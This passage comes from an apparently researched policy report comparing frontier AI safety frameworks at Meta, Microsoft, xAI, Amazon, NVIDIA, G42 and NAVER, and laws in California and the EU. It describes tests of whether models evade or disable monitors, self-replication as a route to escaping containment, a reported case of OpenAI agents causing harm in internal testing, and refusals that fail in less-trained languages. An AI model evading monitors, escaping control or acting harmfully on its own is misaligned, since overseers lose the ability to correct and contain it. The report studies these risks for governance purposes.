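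xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, also names all four kinds of weapon in its framework of 30 June 2026, but does not say how capable a model must be before new measures apply. Its models apply heightened safeguards when a user's request shows an intent to make or use such weapons. That trigger would be the same for a weak model and a strong one.

On cyber offence, Amazon and Microsoft both ask whether a model could help a moderately skilled attacker find new security flaws and exploit them. Meta is more specific about its tests, which give a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it as planned until it has tested the model on harder tasks, such as breaking into a network of several computers with standard defences.

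Meta's cyber category also includes large losses from "long form fraud, extortion, and scams". One of its examples is pig butchering, in which a scammer befriends a victim over weeks before asking for money. Such scams manipulate individual people, although Meta has no category called manipulation. They also fit poorly with Meta's rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, since fraud losses build up gradually and banks can respond.

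### Research automation and loss of control

All five companies now cover risks beyond weapons and hacking. Amazon adds the least, only a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon is mainly concerned that such a model could speed up work on weapons and hacking. Its framework has no entry for loss of control.

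Microsoft puts research automation under "Advanced autonomy". A model is rated high if it can do several days' worth of general work on its own and recover from complex errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It is rated critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft therefore requires further review of a model that is very capable at general work, even if it is of no use to an AI laboratory.

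Microsoft also lists loss of control as a "tracked" capability, but its use of the word doesn't imply a threshold. The company says only that it is researching how to test for this hazard and what level of risk to accept.

Meta's approach to loss of control is much more detailed. Meta examines two controls that could fail, testing a model before release and monitoring it in use, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow. It places research automation under testing, because AI systems might gain new abilities faster than Meta can evaluate them.

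If a model consistently completes software tasks of two hours or more, Meta then tests it on tasks typical of its senior research engineers. Meta also looks for signs that AI progress in general is speeding up, such as models repeatedly reaching the top of new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' release. For monitoring, Meta first tests whether a model can pursue a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given. It then tests whether the model can do this while evading or disabling its monitors.

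Unlike Google, Meta could give its strictest ratings to a model that reliably evades monitoring but is poor at AI research. But Meta's example criteria for an acceptable model are not very demanding. One is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control speculative. It still runs tests for deception and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it observes models acting as agents in sandboxes. It mentions replication across servers as something a model might use hacking skills for. Meta treats replication as one way a model could escape containment, and says it is researching that danger. A smaller American developer, Magic, gives "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a place of its own among its four threats, according to METR.

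### Social harms in American frameworks

NVIDIA's framework is the clearest American example of a list that includes social harms. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber offence, CBRN, "Persuasion and manipulation", and "At-scale discrimination". The third includes disinformation and the erosion of democratic values, and the fourth covers bias and unlawful discrimination.

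NVIDIA can include slow harms because it scores risks on a scale, whereas Meta and OpenAI have criteria that a hazard must pass. The formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, so the maximum is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A higher score for detectability means the harm is harder to detect. Suppose a biased model very often causes lasting harm that is hidden and occurs at random. If the harm is instantaneous, it scores 64. If it builds up gradually, the score for speed of onset falls from 2 to 0.5 and the total is 4 × 2.5 × 4 = 40, so the harm has lower priority but is still considered.

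NVIDIA sets no separate threshold for any of the four hazards, and says it was not developing frontier models when it wrote the document. Its one worked example, a model that could spread disinformation, starts with a score of 49, which falls to 5 after safeguards such as blocking toxic prompts. The 49 must be illustrative, because no combination of the published scores produces it. The framework shows that NVIDIA, an American company, regards discrimination as a possible systemic risk of frontier AI, but not that the company would hold back a model for that reason.

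Microsoft considered this kind of harm and left it out of its framework, which covers only threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. It says its broader governance programme deals with "more culturally contextual risks", which depend on how people use a model and on laws and norms that differ between regions. It gives bias and discrimination as examples of remaining risks that it may describe in guidance to customers.

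None of the five companies lists child sexual exploitation as a hazard, but a framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, does. METR records it there under "Malicious Use", and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination under "Harmful Outputs". Chinese documents are therefore not the only ones that cover social harms, although most of the American companies leave such harms out of their frontier frameworks.

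The table gives the status of each hazard. A general promise to evaluate models does not count as watching a hazard unless the company describes tests or research on that hazard.

| Hazard | Meta, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, June 2026 | Amazon, February 2025 | NVIDIA, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Has a threshold | Has a threshold | Watched | Has a threshold | Named only |
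| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Watched | Has a threshold, as part of CBRN | Watched | Has a threshold, as part of CBRN | Named only |
| Cyber offence | Has a threshold | Has a threshold | Watched | Has a threshold | Named only |
| Autonomous replication | Watched | Absent | Named only | Absent | Absent |
| AI research automation | Has a threshold, within loss of control | Has a threshold, within autonomy | Absent | Has a threshold | Absent |
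| Loss of control | Has a threshold | Watched | Watched | Absent | Absent |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent, apart from scams | Watched | Named only | Absent | Named only |
| Content and social-stability harms | Absent | Excluded with a reason | Absent | Absent | Named only (discrimination) |

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Two legal texts now influence these lists. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it.

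The law defines a catastrophic risk in two parts. The first sets the scale of harm, requiring that the developer's model materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI uses the same figures in its governance framework.

The second part requires that the model be doing at least one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

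A developer's framework has to describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law does not specify the thresholds, so two companies can set quite different ones and both comply.

### The European Union's four systemic risks

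The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

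Signatories must always assess four risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, sets out their definitions:

- CBRN covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model makes them easier to cause or more damaging.
- Loss of control has the same basic meaning as in OpenAI's governance framework. Its possible sources include deception, self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems.
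- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In its template, METR suggests considering freedom of expression and concentration of power. Mass discrimination could count as a threat to fundamental rights, but it isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

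Under a passage of the code that METR quotes, signatories define measurable tiers for the risks they identify, rather than only naming those risks, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

### What a developer with a short list would have to add

In November 2025, the risks Meta tracked were more or less limited to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave these as the areas of Meta's most urgent catastrophic outcomes. Meta's framework at the time was version 1.1, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 14 July 2025.

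To cover everything in California's definition, the developer would have to add nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous conduct equivalent to the listed crimes, and models that evade control. If its cyber scenarios all involve human attackers, it would also have to add attacks that a model carries out by itself. Its framework would need to cover internal use too, because a rule about public release would not apply there.

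California would not require an entry for manipulation. An election campaign full of AI-written lies might seriously damage a democracy without injuring anyone or destroying property, and its effects would be hard to attribute to a single incident. A model that ran scams without human oversight might qualify, because theft by deception counts as theft, but only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

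Under the EU code, the developer would also have to add nuclear and radiological weapons and loss of control. It would have to consider more sources of loss of control, including a model's ability to improve or copy itself. It would also have to add harmful manipulation, with risk tiers, and carry out the wider search for systemic risks. The requirements differ because California defines harm by casualties and dollar losses, while the EU also includes damage to rights and to society.

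The EU code lists AI research automation only as one of the sources of loss of control, and California's definition doesn't mention it. Amazon had a threshold for it in February 2025, before either text was final, so the category cannot have originated with these rules.

### Who signed, and what changed afterwards

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. NVIDIA was not on the list. Meta had refused to sign in July, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act.

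Microsoft provides the clearest evidence that the EU code changed a framework. In its change log, Microsoft describes the February 2026 version as an update following completion of the code, SB 53 and New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The first change listed is that Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53 could explain the addition of loss of control but not of manipulation. Microsoft's definition of manipulation, the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", is also very close to the code's.

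xAI made a similar change. xAI (2025) had two categories in its framework of August 2025, malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2025) kept the same two in December, in a version written to comply with SB 53. Harmful manipulation appeared in June 2026, with a footnote saying that the terminology comes from the EU code. xAI attributes its four main risk areas to "early analysis", but a second footnote says that this analysis followed the code too.

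Google added manipulation two months after the code's publication, so the code may have mattered there too, but Google credited its own early research.

Meta, which had refused to sign, added loss of control in April 2026 but not manipulation, so its new list is closer to California's than to the EU's. Meta now also counts a model as frontier if training it took at least 10^26 operations, which is almost exactly California's threshold, but its change log does not give a legal reason for the new category. Manipulation may be missing because Meta's criteria exclude harms that develop gradually or that people can partly remedy, which it leaves to other safety processes.

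Amazon is an exception. It signed the code, but its newest known framework has no entry for loss of control or manipulation. Amazon told the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that it uses this framework to classify the risks of its Nova models. Amazon may cover the EU's other categories in unpublished documents, since the code does not always require a company to publish its full framework.

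Signatories have also been quicker to add risk categories than to set thresholds for them. Microsoft has published no risk tiers for loss of control or manipulation, and OpenAI has published none for manipulation. xAI refers to risk tiers for each category but doesn't give any, although it promised quantitative thresholds in its 2025 frameworks. Microsoft's first-stage screening tests six general abilities, including scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model could be unusually persuasive without standing out on any of them, and Microsoft says it wants to move towards testing for the listed hazards directly.

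Meta also lengthened its list while loosening its commitments. A Critical rating, which meant "Stop" under its previous framework, now means "Develop with Mitigations". A list's length is a poor guide to a company's overall safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose to fourth place, while xAI fell to seventh and received a failing grade.

Lawmakers have also borrowed from companies. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, found that state proposals resembling industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Weapons and cyber offence were standard in company frameworks before California and the EU wrote their lists. Manipulation is better evidence that the law influenced companies, because Microsoft and xAI first listed it after the EU's code appeared, and OpenAI brought it back in its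 governance framework.

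## G42 in the United Arab Emirates

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi that trains AI models and rents out computing power. It announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework, which it had promised in Seoul, on 6 February 2025 (G42, 2025). At that point the EU had not finished its code of practice and California had not passed SB 53, so neither text can explain G42's choice of hazards.

G42 sets thresholds for only two hazards, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and calls this an initial list. In May 2026 G42's download page still offered the framework without naming a newer version. The company has since used the word "framework" for a project unrelated to hazards from models. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes a plan to track American AI chips in G42's data centres.

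### The two thresholds

According to the definition METR quotes, a model reaches G42's biological threshold if it could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also reaches the threshold if it could help design new biological weapons that would do substantially more damage.

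OpenAI splits these dangers between its High and Critical levels. G42 has a single threshold for both, so it would have to tell them apart later, when it chooses safeguards. G42's definition also lacks a baseline like OpenAI's, so its evaluators would have to decide whether a novice could have done the same with a textbook and a search engine.

A model reaches G42's cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets, in a way that could cause critical damage". A model could therefore qualify by shutting down a badly protected water plant, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for automated attacks requires reasonably well-defended targets. But G42's threshold covers only automation, so a model that made a human hacker far more effective without running the attack itself might not qualify, though it could be rated high under Microsoft's framework.

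G42's framework sets no thresholds for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It mentions them under safeguards, which should prevent even a determined user from reliably getting advice on any CBRN weapon. G42 does test for chemical risks. Alongside the framework, it launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

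### A shortcut for weaker models

G42 begins with preliminary tests, using public benchmarks and its own. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in more depth.

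This is a sensible rule for a company that is not at the frontier. If a stronger model can't help a novice make a pathogen, a weaker one probably can't either, so G42 saves the cost of an expert study. But G42 relies on someone else's evaluation, and on benchmarks that may not measure the dangerous ability well. The problem is worst for biological design tools, which are specialised models for work such as designing proteins. Such a tool could be poor at answering questions and still be useful to a weapon-maker. G42 acknowledges that less research exists on evaluating these tools and says it needs to develop measures for them over time.

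The shortcut should also become harder to use, because models that OpenAI already rates High in cybersecurity are poor examples of definitely safe models. G42 would have to compare its models with older or weaker ones, which its newer models are more likely to outperform.

When G42 tests a model, it tries to bring out its full abilities with better prompts, further training and access to tools. It may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that received less safety training.

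### What happens at a threshold

G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against theft. A model at level 1 needs no special measures, and G42 may release it openly. The requirements become stricter from level 2 upwards. At level 3, security has to withstand state-backed thieves. The definition of level 4 security is almost the same, so it gives G42's engineers little idea of what more to do.

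G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the necessary security. These rules are firm by industry standards, but they address misuse by customers and theft by outsiders. The safeguard levels for misuse apply to products that G42 deploys externally. Neither rule is designed for a model that causes harm on its own during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

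### Conflicting accounts of autonomy

G42 has given differing accounts of whether its framework has a threshold for autonomy. In its press release, G42 claimed "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks". G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published in October, repeated the claim. But the list that METR quotes from the framework has only two items, and in its online summary G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions for high-impact use cases".

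The framework is better evidence than the press release, so this report classes both autonomous operation and manipulation as named only. G42 could still argue that it considers autonomy when assessing the other two hazards, since its cyber threshold concerns automated attacks. That would cover a model that hacks without supervision, but not one that evades control in other ways.

It is also unclear whether G42 means loss of control. In *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, Cabral refers to "autonomous operations in specialised fields". That sounds more like an AI system making decisions in a hospital without a doctor's approval than a model resisting shutdown. Both are dangerous, but a developer would need different tests for them.

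The missing threshold matters more now than it did in February 2025. A year later, Essaid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems*, reported that G42 was developing national infrastructure for autonomous AI. The plans include a computing centre able to produce up to 100 trillion tokens a day (a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word) and a system that automates the creation of AI agents. This infrastructure looks like the kind of high-impact use for which G42 said it might add a threshold, although most of the agents may do harmless office work.

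### Why these two hazards

G42 has explained its choice only in general terms, whereas OpenAI's reasons for setting no nuclear threshold are specific enough to dispute. According to Cabral, G42 carried out an internal risk analysis with advice from outside AI safety experts, and looked at autonomous operation as well as biology and cybersecurity. So G42 considered autonomy before leaving it without a threshold. The phrase "potential future additions" suggests that G42 postponed autonomy and manipulation rather than rejecting them, but gives no reason for the delay.

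G42's implementation plan may partly explain its short list of hazards. The plan set aside the first six months for setting up governance, basic security and "capability definitions", and the next six for expanding safeguards and adversarial testing. A company that was still building its procedures had good reason to start with hazards for which other developers already had tests. But G42 is not known to have expanded the list, more than a year after the first phase should have ended.

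G42's framework does not include AI research automation, which METR counts among the three most common threats in company frameworks, along with biological weapons and cyber offence. G42 may have considered the risk remote because its models trailed those of the leading American laboratories.

G42 also had help from two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. METR had helped to originate this kind of framework, so the resemblance between G42's list and American ones is weak evidence that Emirati and American developers reached the same conclusions independently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) all worked at SaferAI when they scored G42 among 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so SaferAI's help to G42 also affects how much weight to give their assessment.

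### Principles without thresholds

G42's general principles cover far more than its two thresholds do. The framework commits the company to fairness, reliability, safety, privacy, security and inclusiveness, and to upholding "societal values". The transparency report expands on this with three core principles (human autonomy, minimising harm and justice) and 21 supporting ones. Reducing misinformation comes under autonomy, and non-discrimination comes under justice.

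G42 applies these principles by assessing risks such as bias and loss of privacy before it develops a system and again before it deploys one. A review committee can halt a project that does not meet ethical standards, and a second committee handles frontier models and sensitive uses. G42 could therefore stop a biased recruitment tool without consulting its list of frontier hazards.

The framework includes some content harms in its description of level 2 safeguards, which should block misinformation campaigns, fraud material and "illicit video/text/image generation", along with weapons advice and cyberattacks. But G42 ties its levels to the capability thresholds, and neither threshold concerns content. A model that was extremely good at political propaganda but useless for biology and hacking would cross neither threshold, even though level 2 is meant to prevent propaganda.

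Neither the thresholds nor the six principles mention religion or public order. G42's closest related work is on Arabic-language models. It runs AraGen, a public ranking that scores Arabic answers for harmlessness as well as accuracy, and is researching guidelines that "reflect local values and regulatory expectations". It also tests how models respond to prompts about misinformation, with particular attention to the UAE. The company says its practices align with the UAE's AI ethics guidelines, whose priorities include fairness, accountability and transparency. The framework has no category for religious or political speech, so any ban on it would have to come from Emirati law or G42's product rules.

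| Hazard | Status in G42's framework, February 2025 | Treatment elsewhere at G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Has a threshold | Tests on the X-Risks Leaderboard |
| Chemical weapons | Named only, as part of CBRN | Tests on the X-Risks Leaderboard |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named only, as part of CBRN | None known |
| Cyber offence | Has a threshold | Tests on the X-Risks Leaderboard |
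| Autonomous replication | Absent | None known |
| AI research automation | Absent | None known |
| Loss of control | Named only, as autonomous operation | A general principle of human control |
| Harmful manipulation | Named only | Principles and tests on misinformation |
| Content and social-stability harms | Named only, under safeguards | Principles and reviews on bias, privacy and misinformation |

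G42 publicly commits itself to societal values in its principles but keeps most social harms out of its thresholds. Microsoft's broader governance programme and its frontier framework differ in much the same way. This supports the view that the type of document strongly influences which harms a developer lists, although METR and SaferAI's involvement makes G42 a less independent example than it first appears.

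### Models that G42 buys, sells or hosts

G42's framework covers only part of its business. The company trains its own Jais models, but miclchen's *Could G42 become a frontier AI developer?* describes how G42's subsidiary Core42 also rents advanced chips to cloud customers through a self-service portal. G42 promises to test "our models". That promise doesn't obviously apply if a customer trains a dangerous model on rented chips or runs one that another company made. In the second case, the other company's framework might apply, if it has one.

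G42 uses a checklist of more than forty questions to review AI that it buys. Its reviewers can reject a product if the risks are too high or if the supplier reveals too little about them. G42 says the questions cover subjects including legal compliance, training data, privacy and tests for bias, which mostly reflect its principles. It does not mention biological or cyber capabilities, though a supplier with a good framework of its own could presumably fill some of that gap by sharing its test results.

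G42 can also attach conditions to the models it supplies. It may limit what a buyer can use a model for, or require the buyer to tell people that they are talking to an AI. These conditions could help prevent misuse, but they depend on the buyer's cooperation and can do little about a model that anyone can download.

Computer Weekly reports that a scheme called Digital Embassies lets governments run their systems on infrastructure in another country while keeping those systems under their own laws. Core42 provides the technical side. G42 may therefore host services under several sets of rules on speech, which would make a single list of forbidden content hard to apply. A threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem, since few governments would want an exception.

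### Other developers in the Gulf

G42 was the only Gulf company on METR's December 2025 list of 12 developers with published safety frameworks. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, had also promised in Seoul to publish one but was not on the list. The list also did not include MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university that founded a responsible-AI institute with G42 and Microsoft, or HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, neither of which was among the original 16 Seoul signatories.

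These organisations may have such a document even though METR doesn't list one, and any of them may have published one since. But G42 is the only known example, and one company can't represent the Gulf. G42 has American partners and advisers, and it trained its Jais models on computers in the United States. A Saudi developer, or an Emirati one without those ties, might have listed different hazards.

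## NAVER in South Korea

NAVER is a South Korean internet company that runs search and shopping services and trains its own language models, HyperCLOVA X. Like G42, it promised at the Seoul summit to publish a frontier safety framework, and it published one on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks later. Version 2.0 followed on 7 July 2026. The first version mainly covers catastrophes, while the second covers what can go wrong when millions of people use AI to search and shop.

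### Two risks in 2024

In its first framework, NAVER (2024) listed two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which excludes the automation that exists today. This threshold is much higher than in the American frameworks, some of which count a model evading its monitors as loss of control.

In the Korean version, NAVER (2024) says that this risk does not grow steadily as AI performance improves, although some people believe it could arise once systems are advanced enough. NAVER monitors the risk because the public is worried. The English version omits NAVER's doubts about the risk and says that NAVER takes it seriously.

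NAVER defines misuse as using AI to make biochemical weapons, or using a system against its intended purpose. The Korean text adds that this can happen however advanced or basic the system is. This is probably why NAVER looks for misuse by asking what a system is for rather than measuring its capabilities. OpenAI and Google instead tie the danger to a model's capabilities.

### Reviews every three months

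For loss of control, NAVER has a "risk assessment scale" that sorts AI into three classes. "Hyperscale AI" needs no regular review. "Frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems that exist now or will in the next few years, needs a review every three months. NAVER will decide how to review "future AI" once it knows what such systems can do.

NAVER also gives a frontier system an extra review whenever its capabilities increase sixfold, and suggests training compute as a rough measure. If one model took 10^24 operations to train and its successor took 6 × 10^24, NAVER would review the successor without waiting for the end of the quarter. A sixfold increase every quarter would be a 1,296-fold (6^4) increase in a year, so the trigger matters mainly for a single large jump. If NAVER used compute alone, a model that improved through better training methods would not trigger the extra review.

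The scale determines when NAVER's staff review a model, but NAVER names no test for loss of control, no result that would count as alarming and no measure that would follow. Loss of control therefore has the status "watched", even though the framework contains a number that looks like a threshold. It is also unclear whether NAVER's own models count as frontier AI. On a strict reading, a developer that trails the leaders might have no models to review.

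### A matrix for misuse

NAVER assesses misuse with two questions: whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and how much it needs safeguards.

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release the system and monitor it | Hold it back until further measures reduce the risk |
| Special | Release it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

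NAVER's example of a special purpose is "biochemical weaponization" in the English version, but the development of biochemical substances in the Korean. The Korean wording must be the intended one, because the matrix lets authorised users have some special-purpose systems, and NAVER surely meant something like a research model for trained chemists, not a tool for making weapons. NAVER's English press release also uses the phrase "biochemical material development".

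NAVER promises to block special abilities in general-purpose systems. For example, if a HyperCLOVA X chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent, NAVER would have to suppress that ability before release.

The matrix counts as a threshold because NAVER attaches a measure to each level of risk. The threshold is loose, since NAVER doesn't explain how staff should tell a high need for safeguards from a low one and names no test of biological or chemical ability. NAVER's definition of misuse doesn't include cyberattacks, which appear only as one of seven topics in a public red-teaming event in April 2024, where participants tried to provoke harmful answers from language models. The other topics included disinformation, illegal content and bias.

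### Nine cells in 2026

NAVER (2026) bases version 2.0 on the people and interests that an AI service might harm. It names three protected groups: users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem". It combines these with three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. NAVER calls the resulting nine-cell grid its AI Risk Taxonomy.

NAVER gives no examples for the nine cells and does not define the ecosystem, which presumably includes the merchants and other businesses that depend on NAVER's services. Its explanations of the three values mention the ecosystem only under economic value, so the cells on the ecosystem's physical safety and on discrimination against it have no explanation.

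NAVER gives three reasons for the new version:

- It is building AI into its existing services, and the same model can pose different risks in different services.
- A single service now often combines several models, some of them from other companies, so problems can arise from the combination.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

NAVER's head of AI safety policy, Song Dae-seop, presented the framework in Seoul the day after its publication. He argued that the problem had grown from making one model safe to safely running services used by tens of millions of people, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026).

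These are good reasons to add a review of services, but they don't explain why NAVER would stop reviewing models for catastrophic risks. NAVER writes that safety management must "extend from the model to the service", and if a service is built from five models, NAVER has more models to check.

### Uses and compute in the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act has separate rules based on how AI is used and how much computing power was used to train it. "High-impact AI" is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain areas, such as healthcare, hiring and lending. A model of any size can qualify, including a small program that screens job applicants.

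Article 32 instead applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout these systems' lives, whatever customers use them for. This is closer to the American and European rules for frontier models. In a presentation, the government's AI Safety Institute lists support for this safety work among its legal duties and divides AI risks into malfunction, misuse and social or systemic risks (Korea AISI, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report*, which the presentation also summarises, divides risks similarly, putting loss of control under malfunctions and CBRN under malicious use.

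NAVER's new categories follow the Act's rules on high-impact uses. The framework defines a "special domain" as the areas where high-impact AI under the Act is used, but it has no equivalent of the compute rule. The 2024 version was closer to that rule because it used training compute to decide when a model needed another review. If a NAVER model exceeds the legal compute threshold, the company will have duties under Article 32 even though its framework doesn't mention them.

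NAVER's impact matrix combines the domain of a service with its scope and its expected impact on the protected groups and values:

| Type of service | NAVER's rating | What NAVER does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets safety measures suited to the service in advance |
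| General domain, broad scope or high expected impact | Notable risk | Sets safety measures suited to the service in advance |
| General domain, narrow scope and low impact | Low risk | Sets safety measures, then responds to problems after launch |

### Classifying a shopping agent

NAVER has an AI shopping agent but has not published a classification of it. Its method is still clear enough to try on a hypothetical agent that can recommend and buy products. The first step is to look for possible harms in each cell of the grid.

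| Value | Users | Members of society | AI service ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and physical safety | The agent recommends a heater that can catch fire | The fire spreads to a neighbour's flat | No obvious example |
| Economic value | The agent orders from a fake shop | A thief uses the agent to spend money from a stolen card | Fake reviews push honest sellers out of the recommendations |
| Unjust discrimination | The agent shows older shoppers higher prices | The agent repeats insulting claims about an ethnic group | The agent ignores small sellers for no good reason |

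The next step is to identify the agent's domain. Ordinary shopping isn't a high-impact area under the Act, so the agent belongs to the general domain. It would move to the special domain if it also decided who could buy on credit, because the Act counts loan assessments as high-impact.

The reviewers then consider the agent's scope, which is fairly narrow if it only compares and buys products. NAVER's AI Tab, a conversational search service, has a broader scope. According to 박, in *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개*, it recommends places as well as products and connects people to shopping and booking, and more than four million people used it in roughly the two months after its trial launch in April 2026.

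Finally, the reviewers estimate the impact. An agent that only lists heaters would probably be low risk, so NAVER could launch it with basic safety measures and correct faults later. An agent that can spend the user's money could do more damage. If the expected impact were high, it would be a notable risk, and NAVER would have to choose suitable measures before launch, perhaps having the agent ask for confirmation before each payment. If the agent also made credit decisions with a high impact, it would get the top rating and need an impact assessment.

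NAVER has no numerical threshold between high and low impact, so two teams could reasonably rate the same agent differently. The company tries to keep decisions consistent through CHEC 2.0, a consultation process in which service teams work with its AI Safety Center. Lee reports that NAVER used this process for AI Tab at every stage from design to launch.

### Where weapons and loss of control went

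The English text of version 2.0 of NAVER's framework does not mention CBRN weapons, cyber offence, replication or loss of control. NAVER says it based the new taxonomy on the misuse risks in its 2024 framework, but it gives no reason for leaving out the other half of that framework.

The grid could cover some of the missing hazards. People who died in an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would count as members of society whose lives NAVER wants to protect. But the neighbour in the burning flat would fall into the same category, because the grid doesn't separate a single accident from a mass killing. Nothing in it would prompt an evaluator to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. A list of victims and interests is useful to a team that designs a shopping service, but people who test models also need a list of dangerous abilities.

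NAVER may be more specific internally. In September 2026 it published a progress report on applying the framework. According to 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026), the company has divided its risks into 110 items and carried out 10,000 checks. Some of those items could well concern weapons or hacking, but the framework does not require them to.

NAVER's response to a high risk has also weakened. In 2024, NAVER said it would not release a system with a special purpose and a high need for safeguards. In 2026, a high rating leads to an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. NAVER no longer promises to stop a launch, but it still could, because it checks whether a service meets its safety standards and its board has the final say on AI safety.

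The focus on services leaves another gap. In 2024 NAVER planned to work with partners abroad to develop "sovereign AI", models built around a country's own language and culture. A foreign government could run such a model outside any NAVER service, where the framework would be of limited use. The framework's 2024 version covered AI systems in general, including the models themselves.

NAVER expects to add risks on only one subject, autonomous agents. It says that AI services are starting to reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and that it will examine which new risks it needs to define. This could bring back loss of control as a risk, though probably in a more modest form than the disempowerment of humanity.

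### Whether the 2024 commitments still apply

NAVER has not clearly said whether version 2.0 replaces the quarterly reviews. It still offers the 2024 framework on its website, and the cover names the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. NAVER founded that centre in March 2026, so somebody updated the file after that date. The file's definitions, review schedule and misuse matrix are the same as in the web version that NAVER (2024) posted in August 2024. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) describes the new framework as covering the performance and risk level of AI models as well as user protection, which also weakly suggests continuity.

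Version 2.0 calls the older framework "Beta", a label the 2024 document does not use for itself, and treats it as an earlier stage of the same project. The updated file still assigns day-to-day discussion of risks to NAVER's Future AI Center, which has no role in the new governance structure, so NAVER seems to have changed the cover without checking whether the rest was still accurate.

Version 2.0 is more naturally read as replacing the 2024 framework. If so, NAVER has a problem with its Seoul commitments, which require it to set thresholds for severe risks. The 2024 framework made a rough attempt to set them, but version 2.0 on its own does not. NAVER could settle the matter by stating that the reviews continue and publishing the latest result.

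### LG's list of 226 risks

LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE models for the LG group, has a far longer list than NAVER. It presented the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, or K-AUT, at the India AI Summit in February 2026. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) gives the full list, which has four domains:

- Universal Human Values has 55 risks, including violence, discrimination and loss of privacy.
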